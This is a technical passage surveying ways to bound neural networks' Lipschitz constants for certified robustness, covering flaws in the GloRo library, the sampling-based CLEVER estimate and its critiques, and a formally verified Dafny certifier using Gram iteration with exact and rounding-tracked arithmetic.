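Tobler and colleagues reported the normalisation and tie errors to the developers as issues 8 and 9 on the project's GitHub. They did not count underflow as a bug, since they consider it an inevitable result of using floating-point numbers.

The released package shows no sign of a fix. Leino and colleagues offer version 1.1.1 on the Python Package Index, from which most users would install it. According to Safety CLI's *Gloro*, a 2025 listing by a company that scans Python packages for vulnerabilities, that version added a way to get the largest certified radius and improved some gradients. None of the three faults appears in the release notes. The notes may be incomplete, but an ordinary installation probably still has all three.

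The source code on GitHub may be different. OpenTrain, a site that rates implementations of research papers, dates its last update to 7 August 2025 but does not describe the change, so it is unclear whether the developers have fixed either reported error. The library's documentation says to run power iteration to convergence before certifying, which addresses unfinished iteration but does not correct the normalisation or the handling of ties.

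## CLEVER, an estimate from sampled gradients

CLEVER, like power iteration on a finished model, runs after training but returns an estimate instead of a bound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. The method estimates the Lipschitz constant of the margin within a ball around one input, then divides the margin by that estimate to get a radius. In 2018, formal verification could handle only very small networks, whereas CLEVER ran on full-sized image classifiers.

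### From gradients to a radius

The gradient of the margin at a point is the vector of its partial derivatives, and the gradient's length is the steepest rate at which the margin changes there. The Lipschitz constant within a ball is the largest such rate. Weng and colleagues showed that this reasoning also covers ReLU networks, whose scores have kinks. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient at one point, but nobody can check every point in a ball, so CLEVER samples:

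1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius R around the input, compute the gradient length at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which takes 512,000 gradients.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima.
4. Take the upper endpoint a of that distribution as the local Lipschitz constant. The score is m(x)/a, or R if that is smaller.

This gives the score against one competing class. The overall score is the smallest across all of them.

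The fit is there because the largest sampled gradient can't exceed the true maximum, and may be well below it. Extreme value theory describes how the largest of many independent draws behaves. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if this maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a distribution at all, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end:

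G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

Here G(y) is the probability that a batch maximum is at most y, b sets the spread, and c sets the shape. The fit extrapolates the upper limit of the maxima from how they thin out near the top. Wood and Zhang had already applied the same theory in 1996 to slopes between pairs of points, for functions of one variable.

Extreme value theory only partly supports CLEVER's use of a reverse Weibull distribution. The maxima of some bounded quantities follow a Gumbel distribution instead, which has no upper limit. ReLU networks pose another problem because their gradient is constant on each linear piece. Weng and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values. With enough samples per batch, nearly every batch then has the same maximum, so the maxima have no smooth limiting distribution.

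The case for the reverse Weibull curve is therefore mostly empirical. Between 93.3% and 100% of the images passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, depending on the network, distance and target class. But a good fit to the sampled maxima is not evidence about regions that no sample reached.

### How samples miss the steepest region

This example has a single input variable, an input at 0 with a margin of 0.5, and R = 1. To the right of 0, the margin falls by 0.5 per unit, except between 0.200 and 0.201, where it falls by 500 per unit. To the left of 0, it rises by 0.5 per unit. The margin is 0.4 at the start of the steep segment and reaches zero at 0.2008, so an adversarial example lies just beyond that point.

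A random point between −1 and 1 lands in the steep segment with probability 0.0005, so all n samples miss it with probability (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ, which is 61% for 1,000 samples and 0.7% for 10,000. If they all miss, every sampled slope has size 0.5, the estimated constant is 0.5, and the score is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, about five times the true robust radius. Extreme value theory can't correct this estimate, because the 500 maxima are identical and contain no evidence of a larger slope.

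CLEVER's 512,000 samples would almost certainly hit this segment. If the segment were a thousand times narrower and a thousand times steeper, they would miss it with probability 77%, even though the adversarial example would be just as close.

The problem is worse for images because they are high-dimensional. In a d-dimensional ball, the share of the volume within a fraction r of the radius from the center is rᵈ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and Weng and colleagues sampled from a ball of radius R = 5 around it. The probability that a uniformly drawn point lies within 4.9 of the image is 0.98³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻²⁷, so practically every sample is between 4.9 and 5 away. Attacks on their convolutional CIFAR-10 network succeeded at an average distance of about 0.2. Gradients near the ball's surface may be larger or smaller than those close to the image, and it is impossible to tell which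 from the samples.

### The 2018 results

Weng and colleagues tested 11 networks: four each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and three for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They compared the scores with the distances at which attacks found adversarial examples. An attack's distance is an upper limit on the robust radius, so any score above it is wrong. The table gives average Euclidean distances for changing the prediction to the runner-up class, using Carlini and Wagner's attack, one of the strongest at the time:

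| Network | Distance found by the attack | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLU | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| MobileNet (ImageNet) | 0.190 | 0.144 |

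For three of these networks, the average score is above the average attack distance, so the score must be too high for at least some images. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, the average score is more than double the average attack distance.

Even when the average score is below the attack distance, scores on individual images can also be too high. For Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack distance on 15% of images with the runner-up class as the target and on 25% with the least likely class. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the share was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. But the true error rates could be higher, because a better attack might find closer adversarial examples, and 25% is already far above the error rate that researchers accept for randomized smoothing.

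No CLEVER score on the ImageNet networks exceeded the attack distance when distance was the largest change to any one pixel value. The scores were several times smaller than the attack distances, which left more room for error.

One batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3 on a single graphics card, so 500 batches would take 24 to 74 minutes for one image and one target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score, and suggested doubling the number until the score stops changing. This stopping rule has the same weakness as the one for power iteration, because the score can stay constant for a long time before a sample reaches a steep region. On the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, extra batches were still changing the score.

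These figures come from networks, attacks and a graphics card that all date from 2018 or earlier, but faster hardware would not remove the sampling error.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows how to make CLEVER's error arbitrarily large. Gradient masking is any change to a network that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust. Goodfellow's example rounds each input value up to the next multiple of 1/255 before passing it to an ordinary, vulnerable network. The rounded value is constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore samples only zero gradients, and the network appears perfectly robust.

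Such a network has no finite Lipschitz constant, so one could say that CLEVER doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a narrow, steep ramp, which makes the constant finite but huge. If the ramps take up one billionth of each step, there is a 67% chance that all 512,000 samples for a 784-pixel MNIST image miss every ramp. Ramps this narrow are finer than the spacing of 32-bit numbers at most pixel values, so a computer would treat them as jumps.

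This leads to his second point, that on a digital computer every non-constant function changes in jumps, so the theory's conditions never hold exactly. A sigmoid unit, for example, flattens out for large inputs, and its gradient can round to zero. His abstract objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." CLEVER gives no warning when the gradient rounds to zero, so a user with a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate failed.

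Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who invented CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argue that the method is for designers who know how their own network processes its input. These designers can run the rounding step normally on the forward pass and treat it as the identity on the backward pass, which restores useful gradients. The team tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images and two masking steps, cutting colour depth from 8 bits to 3 and JPEG compression. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 for reduced colour depth and 0.115 for JPEG compression, so the masking did not inflate the scores.

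The reply deals only with masking that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already conceded that the estimates might be reasonable in that case if the user removes the staircase. The reply does not help someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier, or whose network masks gradients by accident. Weng and colleagues also say that random sampling is likely to escape regions where gradients are masked, but the samples can just as easily miss a narrow steep region. When the backward pass uses a substitute gradient, the result no longer estimates the Lipschitz constant of the network that actually runs.

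The same work adds a second-order score for networks with smooth activations. It takes the gradient length g at the input itself, which needs no sampling, and estimates the largest curvature h in the ball. The margin at distance r is at least m(x) − g·r − h·r²/2, so the radius is

r = (−g + √(g² + 2h·m(x))) / h,

capped at R. Sampling and the fit now supply h instead of the Lipschitz constant, with power iteration computing the curvature at each point. Both the sampling and the power iteration tend to make h too low and the radius too large. On a CIFAR-10 network the second-order score was higher than the original for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class. Weng and colleagues count this as an improvement, but a higher score is better only if it is still below the true radius.

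### Errors against exact constants

Attacks reveal only some of the errors. For small ReLU networks, a solver can compute the exact local constant, and *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* used one to measure how far off CLEVER's estimates are. The MNIST networks had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and distinguished only 1s from 7s. The table shows the average error in the Lipschitz constant, where a negative error means a radius that is too large:

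| Networks | Region | Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | CLEVER | Time for CLEVER | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Each pixel changes by at most 0.1 | −42% | −37% | 20.6 s | 69.2 s |
| MNIST | Pixel changes total at most 0.1 | −44% | −38% | 6.9 s | 4.6 s |
| MNIST | Pixel changes total at most 0.2 | −35% | −27% | 23.0 s | 4.3 s |
| Trained on synthetic data | Every input from 0 to 1 | −33% | +28% | 1.8 s | 38.8 s |
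| Random weights | Every input from 0 to 1 | −30% | −13% | 1.4 s | 18.8 s |

A constant that is 37% too low inflates the radius by 59%. On MNIST, fitting a curve and sampling 512 times as many gradients reduced the error by only 5 to 8 percentage points compared with taking the largest of 1,000 samples. On the synthetic data, the fit overestimated the constant, so CLEVER's estimate isn't always too low, and no fixed correction factor would make it a sound bound.

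In two of the five rows, the exact solver was also faster, though that holds only for tiny networks. In the first row's setting, a sound local bound called Fast-Lip was 63% too high but took 0.002 seconds to compute. Several of CLEVER's inventors developed Fast-Lip, and their paper, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), states that CLEVER is not a certified lower bound.

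### What the score can still be used for

Later work classifies CLEVER similarly. *LipBaB* (2021) calls it a heuristic, and Luo and colleagues' 2026 review describes it as scalable and often tight, but without formal certificates. It is fair to call CLEVER tight compared with the product bound, which was more than three times the true constant on the MNIST networks in the first row, but less fair compared with the exact values.

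A CLEVER score that is wrong in absolute terms may still rank models or inputs correctly. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses CLEVER as a baseline for ranking CIFAR-10 models, and its own gradient-based measure gives the same order. But the ranking can also be wrong. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* (2022), a device-identification network's average CLEVER score fell from 0.0056 to 0.0045 after training on adversarial examples, while a measure based on an actual attack rose from 0.0616 to 0.0648.

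*A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) tested how well the CLEVER score separates images that an attack fools from images that withstand it. The two groups overlapped by roughly 10% to 18% in the reported cases, so a low score is a reasonable guide to which images to examine first. The paper's own score was about a thousand times faster to compute. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) looks for vulnerable classes of network traffic. It uses the name CLEVER for an average distance, so its figures may not be comparable with the 2018 scores.

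The raw samples are useful even without a curve fit. Apart from rounding error, the largest sampled gradient length is a rate of change that the network attains, so it limits how far a sound bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, as the optimizer's result did for Leino and colleagues' MNIST network.

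## A formally verified certifier that computes its bounds once

Tobler, Syeda and Murray's certifier, like CLEVER, runs on an already trained network, but it returns upper bounds instead of estimates, and a machine-checked proof covers the code that computes the bounds. Tobler and colleagues wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a written specification, and presented it in 2025 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. They built it partly because they had found faults in the GloRo library.

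### Two stages

The offline stage reads the weights and uses the product formula to compute a Lipschitz bound for the margin between each pair of classes. It runs once per model and stores the results.

The certification stage runs once per output and uses the stored bounds to apply the margin check to the scores. It identifies the top class to skip by its position in the list rather than its score, so a competitor tied with it is still checked and blocks the certificate.

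Because the certifier never runs during training, Tobler and colleagues could replace power iteration with a slower method whose estimates are never too low.

The design also keeps the proof small. Formally verifying a program takes roughly ten times as much effort as writing it, so a complicated certifier would be very hard to verify. Most earlier approaches to formally verified robustness involve reasoning about the network itself, which takes more work as the number of neurons grows. Tobler and colleagues instead verified a short program once, and the proof holds for every network that the program accepts.

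Certifying one output takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading the scores from text and printing the answer. The size of the network doesn't affect this time, because the check uses only the scores. Tobler and colleagues cite median times of 10 milliseconds to 7.3 seconds per output for other methods on comparable networks.

### Gram iteration

The product formula needs an upper bound on the spectral norm of every layer but the last. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to get one in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. Their method repeatedly replaces a matrix by its Gram matrix, the product of its transpose and itself:

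W₀ = W, and W_{k+1} = W_kᵀ W_k.

It relies on three facts:

- The spectral norm of WᵀW is the square of the spectral norm of W, because the singular values of WᵀW are the squares of those of W.
- The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. Its square is the sum of all the squared singular values, and the spectral norm is only the largest of them.
- The gap between the two norms closes as the iteration proceeds. If the second singular value is 0.9 times the first, the ratio falls to 0.81 after one iteration, then to 0.66, 0.43 and 0.19, so the largest value soon accounts for nearly the whole sum.

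Since each iteration squares the norm, the spectral norm of W_k is ‖W‖ raised to the power 2ᵏ. The Frobenius norm of W_k is at least as large. Taking the square root k times gives

‖W‖ ≤ ‖W_k‖_F^(1/2ᵏ),

where the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm. For diag(1, 0.9), whose true norm is 1, one iteration gives diag(1, 0.81). The Frobenius norm of that matrix is √(1 + 0.6561), or 1.287, and its square root is 1.134. Further iterations bring the bound down quickly:

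| Gram iterations | Bound on the norm | Product of eight such bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.345 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 1.134 | 2.74 |
| 2 | 1.046 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 1.011 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.001 | 1.01 |

Power iteration's estimate for the same matrix rises from 0.951 towards 1, so stopping it early can produce false certificates. Stopping Gram iteration early only loses certificates, but it can lose many of them. On Murray's test networks, the plain Frobenius norm and a similar closed formula were 4 to 16 times too high for each hidden layer, which would leave no input certified.

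The iteration also limits how loose the bound can be. If a matrix has r non-zero singular values, its Frobenius norm is at most √r times its spectral norm, so after k iterations the bound is too high by a factor of at most r^(1/2ᵏ⁺¹). For r = 128 and 11 iterations, the overestimate is at most 0.12%. This limit holds however close together the singular values are, and the method uses no start vector that could miss the leading direction.

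In the earlier example, with one singular value of 1 and 9,999 of 0.9, power iteration stalled for most of its first 20 iterations. On the same example, Gram iteration starts at a useless 90 but reaches 1.041 after five iterations and 1.0001 after six.

The disadvantage of Gram iteration is that each iteration multiplies two matrices. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, about 500 times as many as one power iteration. Gram iteration also needs the whole matrix in memory, whereas power iteration only needs to run the layer.

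Delattre and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random matrices of size 2,000 × 1,000. Gram iteration reached the limit of machine precision within 15 iterations on every matrix, while power iteration needed at least 90 and in some runs 5,000. Gram iteration also took less time to reach the same precision on their graphics card. The comparison somewhat disadvantages power iteration as GloRo uses it, because GloRo starts from the vector stored at the previous update, while each run here started from a random one. Still, the results show that Gram iteration need not be slow. Tobler and colleagues' version is slow largely because it computes with exact fractions.

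### Exact fractions that stay short

Dafny compiles its real numbers to fractions with numerators and denominators of any length. This removes rounding errors, but the numbers get longer. The product of two numbers with 16 decimal places has 32 places, so after 11 iterations the entries could have over 30,000 decimal places. The values also grow, since a norm of 2 becomes 2²⁰⁴⁸, which has 617 digits.

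To keep the numbers short, each iteration does the following:

1. It computes the Gram matrix.
2. It divides every entry by r, an upper bound on the Gram matrix's Frobenius norm, and stores r. No entry of the result is larger than 1 in size.
3. It cuts every entry to 16 decimal places. The cut-off parts form an error matrix E, and the program stores e, an upper bound on E's Frobenius norm.

Cutting off decimals can lower a Gram matrix's spectral norm, so the program adds e to compensate. Weyl's inequality limits how far the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix can move when another symmetric matrix is added to it. Every Gram matrix is symmetric and its largest eigenvalue is its spectral norm, so the norm before the cut is at most the norm after it plus the norm of E, the part cut off. The norm of E is at most e. This correction hardly loosens the bound, because e is below 10⁻¹¹ for matrices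 of the sizes that Tobler and colleagues used.

After the last iteration, the program takes an upper bound s on the Frobenius norm of the final matrix. It then works back through the stored pairs, starting with the most recent, and replaces s each time by

√(r · (s + e)).

Adding e undoes the truncation, multiplying by r undoes the rescaling, and the square root undoes the squaring. The final s is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original matrix.

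Most square roots can't be written exactly as fractions, so the program uses Heron's method to approximate them from above. To approximate √x, it starts with a guess g of x, or of 1 if x is smaller than 1, and repeatedly replaces g with the average of g and x/g. The average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, and the product of g and x/g is x, so every guess is at least √x. For √2, which is about 1.414214, the guesses are 2, 1.5, 1.416667 and 1.414216. The program stops when a step changes the guess by 10⁻¹¹ or less, or after two million steps, and the result is an upper bound in either case.

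### What the Dafny proof covers

A Dafny programmer writes down what must be true before a routine runs and what must be true when it finishes. The verifier then tries to prove that the code meets this specification for every permitted input, not just a set of test cases.

The specification for Gram iteration requires the returned number to be at least the spectral norm of the matrix. No program can compute that norm exactly in general, so Tobler and colleagues defined it as a "ghost function", which is used only in the proof and never runs.

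The routine that computes margin bounds builds the product from the last layer back to the first. The proof shows that after each multiplication, the product is a Lipschitz bound for the margin over the layers covered so far, so once the first layer is included, the bound holds for the whole network.

The certification check has the most important specification. If the check returns "certified" for a list of scores, then those scores are robust at radius ε for every network and every input that could have produced them, provided that the stored numbers are Lipschitz bounds for that network. The program therefore does not need the input, but the user must match the scores to the right model because the check cannot detect scores from a different network.

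The soundness proof relies on the Gram matrix's spectral norm being the square of the original matrix's, and on the Frobenius norm never being smaller than the spectral norm. It doesn't require the bound to converge to the true norm. A program that doubled every norm would satisfy the same specification but certify far fewer inputs, so only experiments can show whether the bounds are tight enough to use.

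### Results on three networks

Tobler and colleagues trained three networks by the GloRo method, removed the extra "not robust" output, and ran the certifier on a 2021 laptop. Each test set has 10,000 images. The gaps in the table are the percentage points by which the verified result falls below the figure from the GloRo library for the same network:

| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
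| Hidden layers | 8 of 128 neurons | 1 of 256, 11 of 128 | 1 of 512, 1 of 256, 6 of 128 |
| Radius | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Gram iterations | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Time to compute the bounds | 17 minutes | about 20 minutes | 19 hours |
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Certified | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Gap in certified share | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| VRA | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Gap in VRA | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

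The MNIST result is 0.3 points below the best VRA that Tobler and colleagues knew of at this radius, which came from a convolutional GloRo network. On Fashion MNIST they beat the best earlier figure they knew of by 6 points. The CIFAR-10 result is weak because VRA can't exceed accuracy, and this network's accuracy is about 30 points below that of the most advanced globally robust networks. Tobler and colleagues suspect that dense ReLU networks, in which every neuron connects to all those in the next layer, lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on CIFAR-10.

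The number of input values accounts for most of the difference in computing time. An MNIST image has 784 values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The first layer's Gram matrix has one row and one column per input value, and the work of multiplying it by itself grows with the cube of that number, so each multiplication takes about 60 times as much work for CIFAR-10. Scaling the 17 minutes for MNIST by this factor and adding the extra iteration gives just under 19 hours, close to the measured time.

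A user with few outputs to certify may not benefit from the fast check. The 19-hour offline stage averages 6.9 seconds per image over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, near the top of the range that Tobler and colleagues cite for other methods. Over a million images, it would average 0.07 seconds. The user also has to repeat the offline stage after any change to the weights, even brief fine-tuning.

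### What the gaps measure

On CIFAR-10, the library certified 30 more images than the verified program did. Failing the sound check is not evidence that an image has an adversarial example within the radius, so the gaps don't measure the library's rate of false certificates.

An image can fail certification because the sound bound is loose. By the limit given above, the product of the CIFAR-10 network's norm bounds may be up to 0.5% higher than the product of the exact norms. Images whose margins fall within that 0.5% would pass with exact norms but fail with Gram iteration, and some or all of the 30 images may be of this kind. Others may have passed only because power iteration returned a norm that was too low. Even those may be robust, since even the product of the exact norms is usually higher than the true Lipschitz constant.

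The gap does limit the number of false certificates. In exact arithmetic, every image that the verified program certifies is robust, and a library with lower Lipschitz values certifies all of those images and some others. Any false certificates on these test sets must therefore be among the extra images (2 for MNIST, 5 for Fashion MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10). This limit applies to networks that Tobler and colleagues trained themselves, but not to weights from an untrusted supplier, such as those of the rescaled MNIST model.

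### Why training can't use these bounds

Tobler and colleagues trained the MNIST network for 500 epochs in batches of 32. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each epoch has 1,875 steps and the whole run has 937,500. Computing the verified bounds takes 17 minutes for this network, so computing them at every step would take about 30 years. It would take about 340 years for the CIFAR-10 network, which they trained for 800 epochs in batches of 256.

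A program a thousand times faster would still add 11 days to the MNIST run, without making the final certificates any sounder.

The exact arithmetic, rather than Gram iteration itself, makes the certifier too slow to use during training. Delattre and colleagues derive a formula for the gradient of the Gram bound and use it to train convolutional networks in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Murray later replaced most of the exact arithmetic while keeping the guarantee for finished networks, which cut the computation for CIFAR-10 from 19 hours to seconds.

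### What a user still has to trust

In the Dafny proof, Tobler and colleagues state the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts about Gram matrices and Frobenius norms as axioms, which the verifier accepts without proof. All three are textbook results, so the main risk is a mistake in writing them down. Anyone relying on the proof also has to check that the definitions of a network and of robustness are correct, though these are short.

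Trusting the Dafny tools is a larger assumption. The verifier translates a program into the intermediate language Boogie, then into logical formulas that an automatic solver such as Z3 checks. The compiler separately translates the program into a language such as C#. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2026) point out in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* that neither tool has a correctness proof, and that earlier work found soundness bugs in both. A bug in the verifier can make it accept a false claim, and a bug in the compiler can change what a correct program does.

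Nezamabadi and colleagues built verified replacements for both tools, but only for a subset of Dafny with integers, Booleans, strings and arrays. The certifier computes with real numbers, so it falls outside this subset.

Other evidence makes a serious tool bug less likely. Murray rewrote the certifier in Python, and the new version reproduced the verified program's outputs exactly on all three networks. A compiler bug that altered those outputs would have made the two programs disagree, unless the Python version had the same error. Anyone can also inspect the original software, which Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) released as *Artifact accompanying the paper "A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks"*.

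The specification assumes that the network computes in exact real arithmetic. This is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, because a deployed network rounds at nearly every operation. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work.

The certifier also accepts only dense networks with ReLU activations and no biases. Tobler and colleagues expect that supporting biases would require only a new definition of how a network computes its output, because biases don't affect the Lipschitz bounds.

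Exact Gram iteration is much harder for convolutional layers. One such layer in Leino and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix, and the iteration would take between two and three years if computing time continues to grow with the cube of the width.

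## Bounding the same norms in seconds with tracked rounding error

Tobler and colleagues' certifier took 19 hours to compute its bounds for a CIFAR-10 network because it did all its arithmetic in exact fractions. Murray later moved the slowest part to ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and kept the bounds sound by adding a bound on the rounding error to the result. The new program takes 19.5 seconds for the same network.

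Nearly all of the 19 hours was spent on matrix products. The Gram matrix of the first layer has 3,072 rows and columns, and multiplying it by itself takes about 14 billion multiplications, with only half of the symmetric result computed. Twelve iterations take about 160 billion. The published times imply about 2.4 million exact multiplications per second for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A laptop processor can do billions of 64-bit multiplications per second, and each takes the same time however many digits the exact result would have.

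### How large the rounding error can be

A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, so nearly every operation rounds its result. The relative error of one operation is at most u = 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Products very close to zero can have a tiny additional absolute error. These limits hold as long as no result overflows (exceeds the largest number the format can store).

Each entry of the Gram matrix AᵀA is the dot product of two columns of A. If A has p rows, the rounding errors in one dot product compound to at most

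γ_p = (1 + u)ᵖ − 1,

which is about p · u. This error is relative to the sum of the absolute values of the products, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that sum is at most the product of the two columns' lengths. Squaring this limit for every pair of columns, adding up the squares and taking the square root gives a limit for the whole matrix. If Ñ is the computed product, then

‖Ñ − AᵀA‖_F ≤ γ_p · ‖A‖_F² + a tiny absolute term.

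For p = 3,072, γ_p is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹³. The right-hand side depends only on the size of A and its Frobenius norm, so the program can bound the error without computing the exact product.

### The algorithm step by step

The program starts with A equal to the weight matrix M. This step involves no rounding, because the 64-bit format can store every 32-bit weight exactly. Each iteration then does the following:

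1. It computes the Gram matrix Ñ of A in 64-bit arithmetic and checks that every entry is finite.
2. It computes c, an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of Ñ, and ξ, the limit on the product's rounding error from the formula above.
3. It divides every entry of Ñ by c in exact fractions and rounds the results to 64-bit numbers, which become the new A. It also computes t, an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of everything that this rounding changed.
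4. It stores c and the total error of the iteration, δ = t + ξ/c. The product error ξ is divided by c because it arose before the rescaling.

The backward pass works as in the exact program, with δ as the stored error. It starts with s, an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of the final A, and replaces s at each step by a rounded-up value of

√(c · (s + δ)).

The last s is the bound on ‖M‖. To see why each backward step is sound, write A for the matrix before an iteration and A′ for the matrix after it. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so

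‖A‖² = ‖AᵀA‖ ≤ ‖Ñ‖ + ξ ≤ c · (‖A′‖ + t) + ξ = c · (‖A′‖ + δ).

If s is at least ‖A′‖, then the square root is at least ‖A‖. The exact program needs no ξ because its products have no rounding error.

Errors from successive iterations hardly accumulate, because each square root halves the relative error. An error from the first iteration passes through one square root, an error from the second through two, and so on. If every iteration added a relative error of 10⁻¹², the total would still be below 10⁻¹².

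The Frobenius norms need their own correction, because the program sums the squared entries in 64-bit arithmetic too. Writing γ exactly for the 1.6 million weights in the first CIFAR-10 layer would take a fraction with more than 80 million binary digits, so Murray uses the slightly larger n·u/(1 − n·u), where n is the number of entries. The correction also includes an absolute term that keeps c above zero even if every square underflows. The GloRo library has no such term, and it returned a Lipschitz constant of 0 for the toy network with tiny weights.

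The proof holds only if the 64-bit results are finite and the matrix has fewer than 2⁵² entries, so the program checks both conditions as it runs and issues no certificates if either fails. Murray reports that the checks never fail in practice, because the rescaling keeps the entries small.

### Using the smaller Gram matrix

A matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm, so the iteration can start from either MᵀM or MMᵀ. The first CIFAR-10 layer has 512 neurons and 3,072 inputs, so one of these Gram matrices is 3,072 × 3,072 and the other is 512 × 512. After the first product, the smaller matrix needs 6³ = 216 times fewer multiplications per iteration. Murray says using the smaller matrix reduced the time for that layer from minutes to seconds.

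This saving doesn't depend on 64-bit arithmetic. With the smaller matrices, the exact program would need only about nine minutes for the CIFAR-10 network at 2.4 million multiplications per second, so much of the improvement on that network comes from the shape of one layer.

The choice doesn't help with square layers. The widest network that Murray tested has five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and four of them have square weight matrices. At the same rate, exact products for this network would take about three hours, whereas Murray's program takes 192 seconds.

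### Times and accuracy

Murray timed the program on six networks with 12 iterations each. Two of them classify EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, and one classifies HIGGS, a table of particle-physics measurements with 28 values per example. The last two columns follow from the layer sizes and the times:

| Network | Hidden layers | Time | Entries in the smaller Gram matrices | Time per entry |
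|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 of 128 neurons | 5.5 s | 0.13 million | 42 µs |
| Fashion MNIST | 1 of 256, 11 of 128 | 10.3 s | 0.25 million | 42 µs |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 1 of 512, 1 of 256, 6 of 128 | 18.4 s | 0.43 million | 43 µs |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 512, 1 of 256, 6 of 128 | 19.5 s | 0.43 million | 46 µs |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 8 of 512 | 90.8 s | 2.1 million | 43 µs |
| HIGGS | 5 of 1,024 | 192.4 s | 4.2 million | 46 µs |

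The time per entry is almost constant, although the work in the matrix products grows with the cube of the width. On HIGGS networks, the total time rose from 2.8 seconds at 128 neurons per layer to 192 seconds at 1,024. That is about fourfold for each doubling of the width, compared with eightfold for cubic growth. The matrix products therefore probably take only a small part of the time, and the remaining exact arithmetic, which handles each entry once per iteration, takes most of it.

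For CIFAR-10, Murray's 19.5 seconds is about 3,500 times less than the 19 hours Tobler and colleagues needed. Tobler and colleagues used a 2021 laptop with an M1 Pro processor, while Murray used one with a newer M4, but the newer processor can explain only a small part of the difference. Murray's time also includes computing a second norm for every layer, that of the matrix of absolute weights, which is needed to account for rounding when the network runs.

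Users with few inputs to certify gain the most, because the time for the offline stage is spread over fewer inputs. Averaged over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that stage now takes 2 milliseconds per image instead of 6.9 seconds, which makes it practical to repeat after each change to the weights.

On the three image networks from the earlier work, the new bounds match the exact program's to within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per layer. Over 12 layers, this changes the product of the bounds by less than one part in a billion. The certified shares of the test sets are the same to two decimal places. Stopping after 12 iterations can already make the bound for a 512-neuron layer up to 0.08% too high, so rounding adds almost nothing to the slack.

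### Formulas that need no iteration

Two classical formulas give a sound bound almost instantly. One is the Frobenius norm. The other is the square root of the product of two numbers, the largest sum of absolute values in any column and the largest in any row.

On Murray's networks, their overestimates of 4 to 16 times per hidden layer multiply to a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ over all the layers. Even a factor of 10⁴ would shrink a certified radius of 0.3 to 0.00003, far less than one brightness level of one pixel.

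This looseness is normal for such formulas. In *Verified Bounds for Singular Values, in Particular for the Spectral Norm*, Rump (2011) notes that both can be too high by a factor of up to √n for an n × n matrix, and that the factor is typically around √n/2. For layers of 128 neurons, √n/2 is about 6, and for layers of 512 it is about 11.

### Why training still can't use the sound bounds

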